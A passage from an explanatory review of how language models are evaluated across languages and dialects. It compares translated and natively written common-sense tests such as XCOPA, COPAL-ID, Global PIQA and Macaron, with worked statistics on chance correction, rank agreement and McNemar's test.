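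½[(S_U − S₀) + (S_UT − S_T)],

where S₀ is the normal score, S_U the score with the English text, S_T the score with the answer taken from the reasoning, and S_UT the score with both. For Swahili this is

½[(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] = 58.6,

or 87% of the 67.2-point gap to English. For German it is only 1.9 points of an 8.5-point gap.

The two studies are compatible because one explains all the errors in a language and the other explains the gap between languages. On Kang and colleagues' hardest problems, for example, Qwen3-4B scored 53.9% in English and 28.8% in Swahili. Giving it the English text raised its Swahili score to 50.4%. That closed 86% of the gap, but about 70% of the Swahili errors remained because the problems are hard in any language. Someone who sorted the Swahili errors by hand could reasonably report that most were failures of reasoning.

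Kang and colleagues' method may overstate how much the model misunderstands, though. The English original also corrects any mistranslation in the Swahili problem, so translation errors could account for some of the 58.6 points. Kang and Kim (2026) provide better evidence that the model is at fault. In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, they trained a model to ask for a translation only when its own understanding was unreliable. This raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy by 8.4 points over standard training, with especially large gains in languages with little training text.

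### Translating there and back

Skorobogat and colleagues propose to measure language ability by *round-trip translation*. The model translates an English text into another language and back. A second model then compares the result with the original and subtracts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passes if it scores at least 80. No one has to write a reference translation, and the second model only has to compare two English texts.

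To check this measure against human opinion, they used ratings from LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. They ranked six model configurations, three models each with and without extended reasoning. Round-trip scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the human ratings, compared with −0.09 for MT-AIME24 and −0.26 for INCLUDE. The formula is

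ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. With six models, 0.94 means that the two rankings are identical except for one swap between neighbours. Random orderings would agree this well only 6 times in 720, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But six configurations of three models are a narrow basis for a general claim. The seven languages in this comparison (Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish) also all have plenty of training text.

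The full test translates 200 texts through eight chains of four languages each and back into English. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, whose errors were almost never misunderstandings, passed 80.0% of the texts on the three high-resource chains but 1.2% on the two low-resource chains, which include Hausa, Amharic, Quechua and Guarani. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in the study, fell from 97.0% on the high-resource chains to 59.2% on the low-resource ones.

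A chain can fail because the model is weak in just one of its languages, so these scores don't show how well a model knows any single language in it. *M-GATE* (2026), which tests translation separately for 29 languages, gives average scores of 0.87 for French, 0.31 for Guarani and 0.30 for Quechua. The scores correlate strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

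Round-trip translation also requires the model to write in the language, while a COPA item only requires it to read. DeepSeek V3.1 got around 90% of the Swahili COPA items right, but its successor, V3.2 with extended reasoning, passed 8.5% of texts on the African chain, which begins with Swahili. A model can therefore follow short sentences in a language even if it writes very poorly in that language or in others in the chain.

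The argument that errors mostly reflect poor reasoning applies poorly to COPA because its items require only easy reasoning. GPT-4 made very few errors on the Slovenian items, so weak reasoning can't explain why it scored 36.5 points lower on the same items in the Cerkno dialect. It improved after seeing a few dialect sentences, which suggests that the drop came mainly from trouble with the dialect rather than from a faulty translation.

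Researchers could check whether a model understood the items by asking it to give an English translation of each one along with its answer, and having a speaker of the dialect read the translations. This would distinguish the model's misreadings from faults in the items. It would also reveal correct answers based on a misreading, which count toward the model's common-sense score.

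## Can a translated test stand in for one written in the language?

XCOPA's Indonesian items describe the same American events as the English ones. A high score on them shows that a model can follow Indonesian sentences about gavels and hamburgers, but not that it knows what people in Indonesia take for granted. To measure that knowledge, someone has to write new items in Indonesia. This is slower than translating and makes languages harder to compare, so it helps to know when a translated test would lead to the same conclusions.

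### COPA items written in Jakarta

*COPAL-ID* (Wibowo, Fuadi and colleagues, 2023) contains 559 new items in COPA's format. Five writers who had grown up in Indonesia and knew Jakarta well each aimed to write at least 110. Every item had to depend on a local custom, a term outsiders wouldn't know, or a feature of the language such as a figure of speech. In one, a man updates his *KK*, and the reader chooses whether he has just married or just graduated. A KK is the official document listing a household's members, so the answer is that he married. In another, a child gets into UI, one of the country's top universities, and the reader chooses whether the family eats *nasi kuning* or *nasi uduk*. Both are rice dishes, but the answer is *nasi kuning* because it is the one for celebrations.

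Two of the other writers answered each item without seeing the label. If either chose the wrong alternative or raised an objection, all five discussed whether to keep, reword or replace the item. The original writer then rewrote each finished item in Jakartan Indonesian, the city's everyday colloquial variety, and a colleague checked that it sounded natural. The two versions share very little wording, with a BLEU score, which measures shared words and phrases on a scale from 0 to 100, of 3.98.

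Two people who had taken no part in the writing answered each version, scoring 95.0% in standard Indonesian and 95.6% in Jakartan. The model scores below date from 2023 and early 2024, so they are out of date, but they compare translated and native COPA items in the same language.

| Test-taker | XCOPA, Indonesian | COPAL-ID, standard | COPAL-ID, Jakartan |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large | 79.4% | 64.2% | 63.0% |
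| BLOOMZ 7B | 76.2% | 66.9% | 58.7% |
| SeaLLM 7B | 77.8% | 73.2% | 64.1% |
| Sailor 7B | 76.8% | 73.9% | 66.1% |
| ChatGPT | 90.8% | 76.7% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 91.1% |
| People | – | 95.0% | 95.6% |

Every model scored lower on the items written in the language than on the translated ones. SeaLLM and Sailor, built for Southeast Asian languages, lost 3 to 5 points, while XLM-R Large lost 15. Wibowo and colleagues attribute the losses to missing local knowledge, and the smaller losses of the two regional models support that explanation.

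GPT-4's gap, though, may come from how ambiguous the items are. People score about 99% on English COPA and 95% on COPAL-ID, so the native items are probably a little more ambiguous. If Indonesians would also score 99% on XCOPA's items, the human score drops by 4 points between the two tests and GPT-4's by 5. ChatGPT's 14-point drop is too large to explain this way. GPT-4's 92.1% came from a prompt that told it to reason like an Indonesian used to Jakarta's culture, and it scored 89.8% without that instruction.

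The writers also left out anything that wasn't distinctively local. A test of ordinary life in Jakarta would include events that happen anywhere, such as falling off a ladder, and many of its items could just as well come from XCOPA. COPAL-ID therefore tests how models handle the most local part of common sense, and its scores probably understate how well they would do on questions about a typical day in the city.

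The events in the Jakartan column are the same, so it isolates the effect of the language variety. People did no worse in Jakartan, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 lost at most about a point, but BLOOMZ, SeaLLM and Sailor lost 8 to 9 points.

Translating COPAL-ID's Indonesian items into English lowered scores sharply. With English solved examples in the prompt, Sailor scored 73.9% on the Indonesian items and 59.6% on the English translations, and BLOOMZ fell from 65.7% to 56.5%. Translating XCOPA's Indonesian items, which were themselves translated from English, had left XLM-R's score unchanged. One COPAL-ID item asks how a neighbour reacted to a burglary. The correct answer uses *gigit jari*, literally "bite the fingers", an idiom for being helpless, and the wrong answer says that he literally bit his finger. In a literal English translation, both answers describe him biting his fingers, so there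 is no way to choose between them.

### Two tests under one name

COPAL-ID covers one city. *Global PIQA*, released in October 2025 and revised in 2026, attempts something similar for most of the world. It has a native part and a parallel part.

Speakers of the languages, mostly language-technology researchers, wrote the native part. More than 350 people in over 65 countries contributed, in exchange for authorship, not pay. The organisers asked each group for at least 100 items that an average native speaker would get right, and encouraged them to use local foods, customs and folklore. One group read its items aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded like everyday speech. Of the 146 groups, 128 drafted everything by hand. Sixteen used a language model to write first drafts, and the two that kept count threw away about 80% or more of the drafts.

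The full collection has 29,100 items, spread very unevenly over the languages. The official native part has exactly 100 two-option items in each of 136 varieties. The organisers picked culturally specific items first, so these make up 59.9% of the official part, compared with 40.8% of the full collection.

"Culturally specific" is a loose label. One of the lead authors, a native English speaker, assigned it mostly from English machine translations. An item qualified if it contained a word with no good English equivalent (such as the name of a local dish), described a tradition or saying, or had an answer that was likely to vary by region. Contributors could also mark their own items. *Global PIQA* acknowledges that readers can often work out the answer without knowing the dish or the tradition. To take an invented example, a question about how to stop a regional stew from burning would qualify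 because of the stew's name, but answering it only requires knowing how stews burn.

The term "native" is also used somewhat loosely. One group wrote its Hungarian and Romanian items in English, and native speakers translated them. Another contributor, a Hindi speaker, wrote 94 items in English, ran them through Google Translate and corrected the result. Such items may be about local life, but their wording can still contain translation artefacts (features introduced by translating).

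For the parallel part, two English speakers wrote questions on matters they hoped were the same everywhere, such as the properties of objects, positions in space, the order of events and simple counting. They based a few on natively written questions that leading models had got wrong. Google's Gemini models drafted the translations, and speakers of the target languages corrected them, changing about 13% of the characters on average. After questions that translation had made ambiguous were removed, 103 four-option questions remained in 131 language varieties.

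### Which part is harder?

Gemma 4 31B, the best open-weight model in the study, averaged 82.4% on the parallel part and 84.9% on the native part. It looks slightly better at local matters than at universal ones. But guessing gives 25% on the parallel part and 50% on the native part, and the chance-corrected scores are

(0.824 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.77 for the parallel part, and
(0.849 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.70 for the native part.

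The order reverses, and the native part now looks harder.

Gemma's averages still don't show that local common sense is harder for it than the universal kind, because the native part probably has a lower ceiling. Fifteen people answered native items in 12 varieties and averaged 95.1%, or 0.90 after correction. Gemma's 0.70 is 77% of that. Nobody measured human accuracy on the parallel part, but the best models get every question right in many languages, so its ceiling must be close to 1. Relative to these ceilings, Gemma's two scores are about equal. The human figure is rough, since contributors who tested their own items may also have written better ones, and the teams corrected some items after these trials.

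### Lingala, Isoko and Ekpeye

Individual languages differ far more. The table shows the best score that any of 146 models achieved in each variety.

| Variety | Parallel | Chance-corrected | Native | Chance-corrected | Culturally specific native items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 1.00 | 96% | 0.92 | 13% |
| Swahili | 98% | 0.97 | 90% | 0.80 | 16% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 0.93 | 76% | 0.52 | 91% |
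| Lingala | 92% | 0.89 | 72% | 0.44 | 53% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 0.55 | 89% | 0.78 | 32% |
| Isoko | 60% | 0.47 | 96% | 0.92 | 40% |
| Idoma | 37% | 0.16 | 75% | 0.50 | 83% |
| Ekpeye | 33% | 0.11 | 65% | 0.30 | 67% |

*Global PIQA* suggests that models know Lingala and Malagasy better than they know the cultures of the people who speak them. That would explain why models can answer questions about melting and stacking in Lingala but not the questions that Lingala speakers wrote. The drop in score between the two is too large to be due to chance. But the Lingala items might also be harder or more ambiguous than those in other languages, and there is no human score for Lingala to rule this out.

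Isoko is a serious example of this problem. A model that gets only 60% on the parallel questions has a weak grasp of the language, so it should not get 96% on any fair test in it. The native Isoko items may be easy to guess from a few familiar words or from the options alone, or the Isoko translations of the parallel questions may be faulty. An easy way to test the first possibility would be to show models only the options.

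The share of culturally specific items in a test doesn't predict models' scores well. All 100 of the Tunisian Arabic items are culturally specific, and the best model got every one right. In Sundanese, a language of Indonesia, only 6% of the items are culturally specific and the best score was 70%, so missing cultural knowledge can't account for most of the errors. The Sundanese test has no parallel version in another language, so it is impossible to tell whether the models struggle with the language or the items are bad.

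Ekpeye's scores are barely better than luck. If 146 models all guessed independently, the luckiest would get about 36% on the parallel part and 63% on the native part. The 65% therefore doesn't show that any model understands Ekpeye. (The test's full table of varieties gives 32% and 70%, which is not much better.)

Scores on native items are safer for comparing models within a language than for comparing languages. If two models do equally well on the parallel questions in Lingala but one does much better on the native items, item difficulty can't explain the difference, because both models answered the same items. A single model's native scores in Lingala and Swahili come from different items, so a gap between them could reflect item difficulty.

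### What the parallel part can show

The parallel part has the same questions in every variety, so it is the better guide to gaps between languages. Gemma 4 31B averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in Sub-Saharan African ones, or 0.84 and 0.47 after correction. It averaged 91.0% in high-resource languages (those with a lot of available text) and 75.0% in low-resource ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, ranged from 100% in English to 32% in Ekpeye.

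For the best models, though, the African shortfall is mostly a failure in a few languages with very little text online. The best score in each language is 89% or higher for 12 of the 16 Sub-Saharan varieties in the parallel part, including Hausa at 99% and Zulu at 94%. The other four are Urhobo, Isoko, Idoma and Ekpeye, all spoken in Nigeria. Speakers also changed Gemini's drafts far more in two of these languages, by 274 characters per question in Ekpeye and 209 in Idoma, compared with an average of 25 over all varieties.

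Models have done much better on the three dialects in DIALECT-COPA. The best models got 93% on the parallel questions in Cerkno, 91% in Chakavian and 100% in Torlak in Latin script. After correction, the Cerkno score is 0.91, while GPT-4's zero-shot score on the Cerkno COPA in 2024 was 0.19. The two scores come from different questions, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of progress, but easier questions are unlikely to account for most of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since the revised study.

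The best scores on the native items were 98% in Cerkno, 86% in Chakavian and 95% in Torlak. The gap between Cerkno and Chakavian is weak evidence that Chakavian customs are less familiar to models than Cerkno ones, because only about a quarter of the Chakavian items are culturally specific and the two sets had different writers.

### Does the translated score predict the native one?

Someone choosing a model for use in Estonia wants to know whether a translated test would lead them to the same model as a native one. They may not care whether the Estonian test is harder than the Lithuanian one. *Proxy validity* is how far a score on a translated test predicts the score on a native one. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues measured it in October 2026, in *Gold vs. Translation*, with 29 open-weight models and five languages. Thellmann had also led the study of translation errors in EU20.

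One study compared MMLU, translated with DeepL, with seven native tests, none of which measures everyday common sense. Skolprov has questions from Sweden's university entrance exam and its licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists. Exam-ET comes from Estonian school exams, and INCLUDE supplied exam questions in Estonian and Lithuanian. The Danish test is the one people take for citizenship and residence permits. NRK-Quiz comes from Norway's public broadcaster. SwedishFacts asks about Swedish people and events, and is the only one without answer options.

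The first measure was Kendall's tau, which compares two tests' rankings by counting how many pairs of models they put in the same order. A tau of 1 means that the tests agree on every pair, and 0 means that they agree on half. The highest value was 0.89 for Skolprov, or agreement on roughly 94% of pairs. The lowest was 0.51 for SwedishFacts, or about 76%.

High agreement is easy to get with models this different. They range from 360 million to 123 billion parameters, and almost any test will put the giants above the dwarfs. So Thellmann and colleagues asked whether the translated score adds anything to what is already known about a model. They fitted two formulas for each native test:

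native score = a + b₁ × log(size) + b₂ × reading

native score = a + b₁ × log(size) + b₂ × reading + b₃ × translated MMLU

"Reading" is the model's score on Belebele in the same language, used as a measure of language skill. R² is the share of the variation in native scores that a formula accounts for. If the second formula has a clearly higher R² than the first, the translated test helps predict native scores beyond what size and reading skill can predict.

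Adding any variable raises R² a little, even a useless one, so the gain needs a test. With 29 models and four fitted numbers, the statistic is

F = (gain in R²)/((1 − R² of the second formula)/25).

This ratio is 0.128/(0.016/25) = 200 for Skolprov and 0.035/(0.612/25) = 1.4 for SwedishFacts. A useless variable would produce a ratio above about 4.2 only one time in 20.

In the table, the last column of numbers divides the gain by what the first formula had left unexplained.

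| Native test | Culturally sensitive items | Kendall's tau | R² without MMLU | Gain from MMLU | Share of the rest explained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | 14% | 0.89 | 0.856 | 0.128 | 89% | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 69% | 0.87 | 0.890 | 0.076 | 69% | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | 86% | 0.85 | 0.934 | 0.041 | 62% | Robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | 45% | 0.88 | 0.954 | 0.024 | 53% | Robust |
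| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 17% | 0.72 | 0.818 | 0.059 | 32% | Marginal |
| Danish citizenship | 95% | 0.82 | 0.951 | 0.009 | 18% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 98% | 0.51 | 0.353 | 0.035 | 5% | Null |

A result counted as robust if the gain was significant, the confidence interval for b₃ excluded zero, and b₃ stayed positive and significant after the removal of any one of the 17 model families. The two marginal results were significant overall but depended on which models were included. For example, neither was significant without the Qwen models. For SwedishFacts, the translated test added nothing detectable.

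Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated test works best when it covers similar content to the native one. Skolprov fits this conclusion well, since 465 of its 545 questions are on medicine, mathematics or physics, which MMLU also covers. Translated MMLU also predicts NRK-Quiz scores well, although most of that test's questions are about Norway, so cultural content matters less than one might expect. Perhaps models that have learned more American facts have also learned more Norwegian ones.

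The exceptions are hard to interpret. The Estonian INCLUDE set has only 224 items, so its scores are noisier, which lowers any correlation. SwedishFacts has the most local content and is the only test in which models must produce the answer themselves, and either difference could explain its null result. A multiple-choice version of the same questions would separate the two explanations.

Size is also a crude measure of a model's general ability, since a recent small model can beat an old large one. Translated MMLU scores may therefore seem useful because they reflect differences in ability that size misses. But even after each model's English MMLU score was added as a further control, the translated score still significantly helped predict results on six of the seven tests, so it provides information that the English score doesn't.

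Native and translated tests can agree closely on the overall ranking but disagree about the top few models, which matter most when choosing one. On Skolprov, the two tests agree on the five best models, but their top threes share only one model, the smallest overlap possible given the same top five. The Lithuanian INCLUDE test gives the same result. A translated test is good enough for drawing up a shortlist, but choosing the best model from that shortlist requires a native test with enough items to separate close models.

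### The same question for common sense

No one has run these regressions on common-sense tests, but the COPAL-ID results allow a rough version of the ranking comparison. Wibowo and colleagues report scores for 12 models on both XCOPA's Indonesian items and the standard Indonesian version of COPAL-ID. Of the 66 pairs of models, 60 come in the same order on both tests, five in the opposite order, and one pair ties on XCOPA. Kendall's tau, adjusted for the tie, is

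(60 − 5)/√(66 × 65) = 0.84,

which is just below the lowest of the four robust results, 0.85 for NRK-Quiz. Three of the five reversals involve XLM-R Large, which did better than Sailor, SeaLLM and BLOOMZ on XCOPA and worse than all three on COPAL-ID. The researchers had tuned its settings on Indonesian items from XCOPA, which may have helped it there.

The translated test ranked these models in nearly the same order as the native one, even though every native item depends on something local. It was much worse at predicting their scores on the native test. ChatGPT's 90.8% on the translated test was 14 points higher than its native score, and XLM-R Large's translated score was 15 points higher. The gap was only 3 points for Sailor, so subtracting a fixed amount from the translated scores wouldn't correct them. Twelve old models in one language are weak evidence, and they were far enough apart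 in ability to be easy to rank.

### The case for translating anyway

Translating a test takes less work than writing one in the language. XCOPA's 600 items cost at most £300 per language to translate. Among tests written in the language, COPAL-ID needed five writers, two reviewers for every item and group discussions of disputed items, and *Global PIQA* relied on hundreds of unpaid researchers. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, call translation "a practical first step" towards tests for India's languages, because writing new ones for every language and ability would take too much human effort.

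A parallel test also lets researchers compare varieties item by item, as with COPA in Slovenian and Cerkno. And translators start from items that have been in use for years. Many researchers have examined English COPA, and once someone finds a fault, it can be corrected in every language version.

Translating a test saves less if the translations have to be good. The Indian project had a language model score each translated item and accepted those that scored at least 98 out of 100. Native speakers then reviewed a random fifth of the accepted items and judged 26.9% of that sample invalid. The share judged valid was 95.9% in Nepali but 46.6% in Tamil. Some of that difference may come from the reviewers, since the reviewers for Nepali edited 60% of the items they saw but called nearly all of them valid. Even on a lenient reading of these results, too many items are bad to rely on a translated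 test that no speaker of the language has checked.

### Native items have faults too

Writing items in the language avoids mistranslation, but the writers can still make mistakes. When contributors to *Global PIQA* reviewed the native part a second time, they changed 7.3% of the items. They replaced 22 of the 100 Malayalam items because these made no sense in the language. In two other sets, many of the labels were reversed. The organisers noticed this only because they spot-checked easy items in English translation, so they could have missed a reversed label on a harder item.

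The Indian project's October 2026 audit found similar problems in MILU, a large set of questions from Indian examinations. The auditors removed 3,567 questions and repaired 751.

| Fault in MILU | Removed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete question | 2,234 | 37 |
| Translation defect | 525 | 482 |
| Missing figure or passage | 480 | 0 |
| Malformed question | 172 | 232 |
| Duplicate options | 156 | 0 |

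Most of these faults arose when someone copied the questions from websites and lost a chart or half a sentence. About a quarter are translation defects, even though people use this test because it is supposed to be local. Three models scored a modest 1.4 to 1.6 points higher on the cleaned version, with the largest gains in the languages that had needed the most repairs.

The same audit examined IndicIFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as using a certain letter a given number of times. The auditors flagged substantially more items in the part that speakers wrote than in the translated part. The faults were in the programs that mark the answers, so this is weaker evidence against native writing than it may seem. Some of these programs assumed English text. One that checked letter counts replaced any letter outside the basic Latin alphabet with a random Latin one, so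 a model that followed an instruction about a Hindi letter could still fail.

COPA and PIQA items don't need such programs, since each has a label and a fixed set of options. The risks for them are a wrong label, two defensible answers or a sentence that makes no sense, which can occur as easily in a native test as in a translated one. To catch all three, COPAL-ID had two people answer every item without seeing the label. Very few translated versions of COPA have had even one person do this in the target language.

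## How should a gap between closed and open-weight models be read?

On most of the tests described so far, the best closed models beat the best open-weight ones. This may be because closed models know more about small languages and dialects, but the two groups also tend to differ in size, settings and how researchers score their answers. Even with only two models and one test, simply comparing losses can lead to the wrong conclusion.

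### Which model lost more in Cerkno?

Ljubešić and colleagues tested GPT-4, a closed model, and Mixtral, an open-weight one, on standard Slovenian and the Cerkno dialect. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 36.5 points lower on the dialect and Mixtral 27.8 points lower, so Mixtral appears more robust to dialect. Adding ten solved examples reverses that ranking, with drops of 24.2 points for GPT-4 and 30.3 for Mixtral. The same reversal occurs in Chakavian.

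The reason is that Mixtral scored only 68.3% in Slovenian without examples, 18.3 points above chance. In Cerkno it scored 40.5%, and it probably fell below chance because some of its answers were unreadable. The ten examples raised its Slovenian score to 80.3% but its Cerkno score only to 50.0%, the level of chance. Its loss grew from 27.8 to 30.3 points because its Slovenian improved. GPT-4 started 46 points above chance, so it could lose much more before reaching that level.

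A score at chance level also doesn't show how weak a model is, because a model that almost understands Cerkno and one that understands none of it may both get 50%. Mixtral's drop in score is therefore only a lower bound on how much the dialect reduced its understanding.

Correcting for chance doesn't fix this by itself. With two options, the correction simply doubles every loss, to 0.73 for GPT-4 and 0.56 for Mixtral in the zero-shot run. It is more useful to ask what share of its above-chance score a model keeps in the dialect:

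(dialect accuracy − chance)/(standard accuracy − chance).

For GPT-4 in Cerkno without examples, this is 9.5/46.0, or 21%.

| Dialect and prompt | GPT-4's loss (points) | Mixtral's loss (points) | Share GPT-4 keeps | Share Mixtral keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerkno, zero-shot | 36.5 | 27.8 | 21% | None |
| Cerkno, ten-shot | 24.2 | 30.3 | 50% | None |
| Chakavian, zero-shot | 18.5 | 12.5 | 60% | 39% |
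| Chakavian, ten-shot | 11.8 | 21.5 | 76% | 32% |
| Torlak, zero-shot | 4.3 | 7.5 | 91% | 65% |
| Torlak, ten-shot | 2.2 | 4.7 | 96% | 84% |

GPT-4 keeps the larger share in all three dialects with both prompts, so the reversal disappears. However, the share is unreliable when a model is weak in the standard language, because the divisor is then small. Mixtral's 65% in Torlak has a standard error of about 13 points if its Serbian and Torlak scores vary independently. For a model that scores 55% in the standard language, the share would be almost meaningless.

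### Comparing answers item by item

Both models answered the same 400 items in every variety, so researchers can compare the answers item by item. *McNemar's test* does the same job as Gordon's program of random swaps, but with a short formula. If b is the number of items that only the first set of answers got right and c the number that only the second got right, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c).

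When there is no real difference, McNemar's statistic exceeds 3.84 only about one time in 20. If b + c is below about 25, an exact calculation is safer.

In the invented example below, a closed model gets 300 of 400 dialect items right (75%) and an open-weight model gets 284 (71%). Each row shows one way this could happen.

| | Both right | Only the closed model right | Only the open-weight model right | Both wrong | χ² |
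|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models mostly fail the same items | 274 | 26 | 10 | 90 | 7.1 |
| The models fail different items | 220 | 80 | 64 | 36 | 1.8 |

The gap is 4 points in both rows. The item-by-item answers show that it is probably real in the first row but could easily be due to chance in the second. The percentages alone would give a standard error of about 3.1 points, which would make the gap look like chance in both rows.

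The totals alone are sometimes enough to show that a loss is probably real. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got 387 items right in Serbian and 370 in Torlak. It missed only 13 in Serbian, so at most 13 items can have changed from wrong to right in Torlak, and χ² must be at least 17²/43, or 6.7. Its loss of 4.3 points is therefore probably real. Mixtral fell from 285 items to 255, but it had missed 115 in Serbian, and any number of those could have changed to right, so its χ² could be anywhere from 3.5 to 30. Without the individual answers, Mixtral's loss is less certain than GPT-4's even though it is larger.

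To compare how much accuracy two models lose on the dialect version, researchers can score each model on each item as 1 if it was right only in the standard language, −1 if it was right only in the dialect, and 0 otherwise. They then subtract one model's score from the other's on each item, average the differences, and use the spread of the differences to estimate the standard error of that average. McNemar's test can't make this comparison because it handles only two sets of answers, and this comparison involves four.

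The published percentages allow only a rough version of this, which treats the four scores as independent. In Cerkno, GPT-4 lost 8.7 points more than Mixtral in the zero-shot run (standard error 4.3) and 6.1 points less in the ten-shot run (standard error 3.9). The first difference is borderline and the second could be due to chance, so neither run firmly shows which model lost more.

### Macaron: 6.8 points against 1.3

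Two models can't represent all closed and open-weight models. *Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 model configurations on questions about everyday life and culture in 20 countries. Two native speakers per country filled in 100 question templates with local facts. In one template, the question is which country a friend with a certain surname was probably born in. The speakers wrote each question in English, then translated it into their own language or dialect. Three other speakers per country answered every question in the local language, and all three chose the same option about 91% of the time.

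The English and local-language versions cover the same facts, so a model that lacks the facts about Ethiopian funerals, for example, should fail both. A drop in score from English to the local language therefore comes mainly from the language. On the four-option questions, this drop averaged 6.8 points for the open-weight models and 1.3 points for the closed models with *thinking* (a setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers).

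These averages combine very different models. The table below divides the open-weight group by size and by whether thinking was on.

| Group | Configurations | English | Local language | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, thinking | 3 | 82.4% | 81.1% | −1.3 |
| Closed, no thinking | 6 | 78.1% | 75.8% | −2.3 |
| Open-weight, thinking (DeepSeek V3.1) | 1 | 76.2% | 75.6% | −0.6 |
| Open-weight, 70 billion parameters or more, no thinking | 4 | 71.6% | 66.7% | −4.9 |
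| Open-weight, 3 to 8 billion parameters | 7 | 51.8% | 43.0% | −8.8 |

Size and thinking seem to explain a lot of the difference between 6.8 and 1.3. More than half of the open-weight configurations are small models, and these lost the most. The only open-weight model that ran with thinking lost less than the average of the closed thinking group, which consists of three Google Gemini models. Among the closed models without thinking, the two cheap ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, lost 6.7 and 5.3 points, about as much as the large open-weight models. The other four lost about a point or less. Closed models may still have some advantage, since the larger ones did better without thinking than most of the large open-weight ones.

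Even the division into closed and open-weight models is uncertain. Elsetohy and colleagues count DeepSeek as open-weight in their main results but list it as closed in their detailed tables. Counting both DeepSeek configurations as closed would raise the open-weight loss from 6.8 to 7.5 points.

A small drop from English to the local languages also doesn't mean a high score. DeepSeek with thinking scored 12.7 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro in the local languages, but it was already 11.3 points behind in English. Most of the gap is therefore not due to DeepSeek's command of the local languages, though someone who saw only the local scores might think so.

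*Macaron* also has true-or-false questions, on which the open-weight models lost only 2.4 points. As with Mixtral in Cerkno, the loss in points is small partly because the models started close to chance, at 60.1% when guessing would give 50%. Relative to their above-chance score, they lost slightly more than on the four-option questions, keeping 76% of it compared with 81%.

Each true statement is paired with a false one about the same situation. The closed thinking models judged both statements correctly in 62.1% of pairs, and the open-weight models did so in only 18.2%. Random guessing would give 25%. The open-weight models often seem to have given the same answer to both statements. A model that calls every statement true would get half of the individual statements right but none of the pairs.

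### What thinking and scoring can change

DeepSeek V3.1 provides the cleanest evidence on thinking in *Macaron* because the same model ran with and without it. Thinking raised its score by 2.2 points in English and 7.2 in the local languages, so its loss from English to the local languages fell from 5.6 points to 0.6. This 5-point drop is almost as large as the 5.5-point difference between the open-weight and closed thinking averages. Part of the drop may come from the prompt, since the one used without thinking required answers with no explanation.

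Thinking doesn't always help. It made little difference to Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse with it, falling from 80.2% to 70.1% in English and from 80.2% to 65.9% in the local languages. The drop is strange because Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely gives unreadable answers, and something may have gone wrong in the run. The closed thinking group has only three models, and this one accounts for all of the group's average loss. The other two gained 0.2 points on average.

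The two groups also differed in scoring. *Macaron* used option probabilities for the open-weight models the team ran itself and written answers for models it reached through a service. To check that this was fair, the team scored six small open-weight models both ways and found no consistent advantage for either method. But Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.2% in English and 43.4% in the local languages by probability, a loss of 10.8 points, and 38.8% and 46.3% by written answer, a gain of 7.5. The written answers may come from a smaller sample, since no whole number of correct answers out of *Macaron*'s 1,977 questions gives exactly 46.25%, the local-language score before rounding. Still, a model's loss from English to another language can depend on the scoring method even when the average over many models doesn't.

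### Which models did Global PIQA test?

*Global PIQA* found that closed models scored higher than open-weight ones on both its native and parallel items. It tested 139 open-weight models and seven closed ones. Because their hardware was limited, the organisers concentrated on open-weight models with 300 million to 120 billion parameters, mostly *dense* ones, which use all their parameters for every token.

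This range excludes the largest open-weight models. In April 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro as the best open-weight models. All three have at least a trillion parameters and a *mixture-of-experts* design, which uses only part of the model for each token. Kimi K2.6, for example, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion in total, according to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*.

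The best open-weight model in *Global PIQA* was Gemma 4 31B, so the study compares the strongest services of three large companies with a model that fits on one or two powerful graphics cards. Scores levelled off at around 30 to 40 billion parameters, but few of the tested models were much larger than that. The plateau is therefore weak evidence about larger models, especially ones with a different design and ten times as many parameters.

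Including the largest open-weight models might narrow the gap without closing it. Artificial Analysis found that the three open-weight trillion-parameter models scored 34% to 36% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, while GPT-5.5 scored 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 45%. Common-sense questions are far easier for these models, so the gap on them could be smaller, at least in languages the models read well.

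The set of closed models was also incomplete. The organisers left out Claude Opus, Anthropic's larger model, because they expected testing it to cost about $400, more than the $314 they spent on all seven closed models combined. They tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead.

The settings also differed. All the closed models ran with thinking on. Gemini and Claude could use up to 1,024 of their 2,048 tokens for thinking, and GPT-5.4 ran at its "medium" level. For 1% to 3% of questions, mostly in languages with little text, GPT-5.4 used up its tokens before it answered, so the organisers reran those questions at the "low" level. The open-weight models also had 2,048 tokens, which leaves room for written reasoning, but the organisers specify a thinking level only for the closed models.

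A program then looked for "The best answer is" followed by a letter, which the prompt had asked models to end with. A small model that chose the right option but phrased its answer differently could therefore lose the point. The effect on the gap is unknown. One could get some idea of it by running one large open-weight model on the same items with and without thinking, and counting the answers the program can't read.

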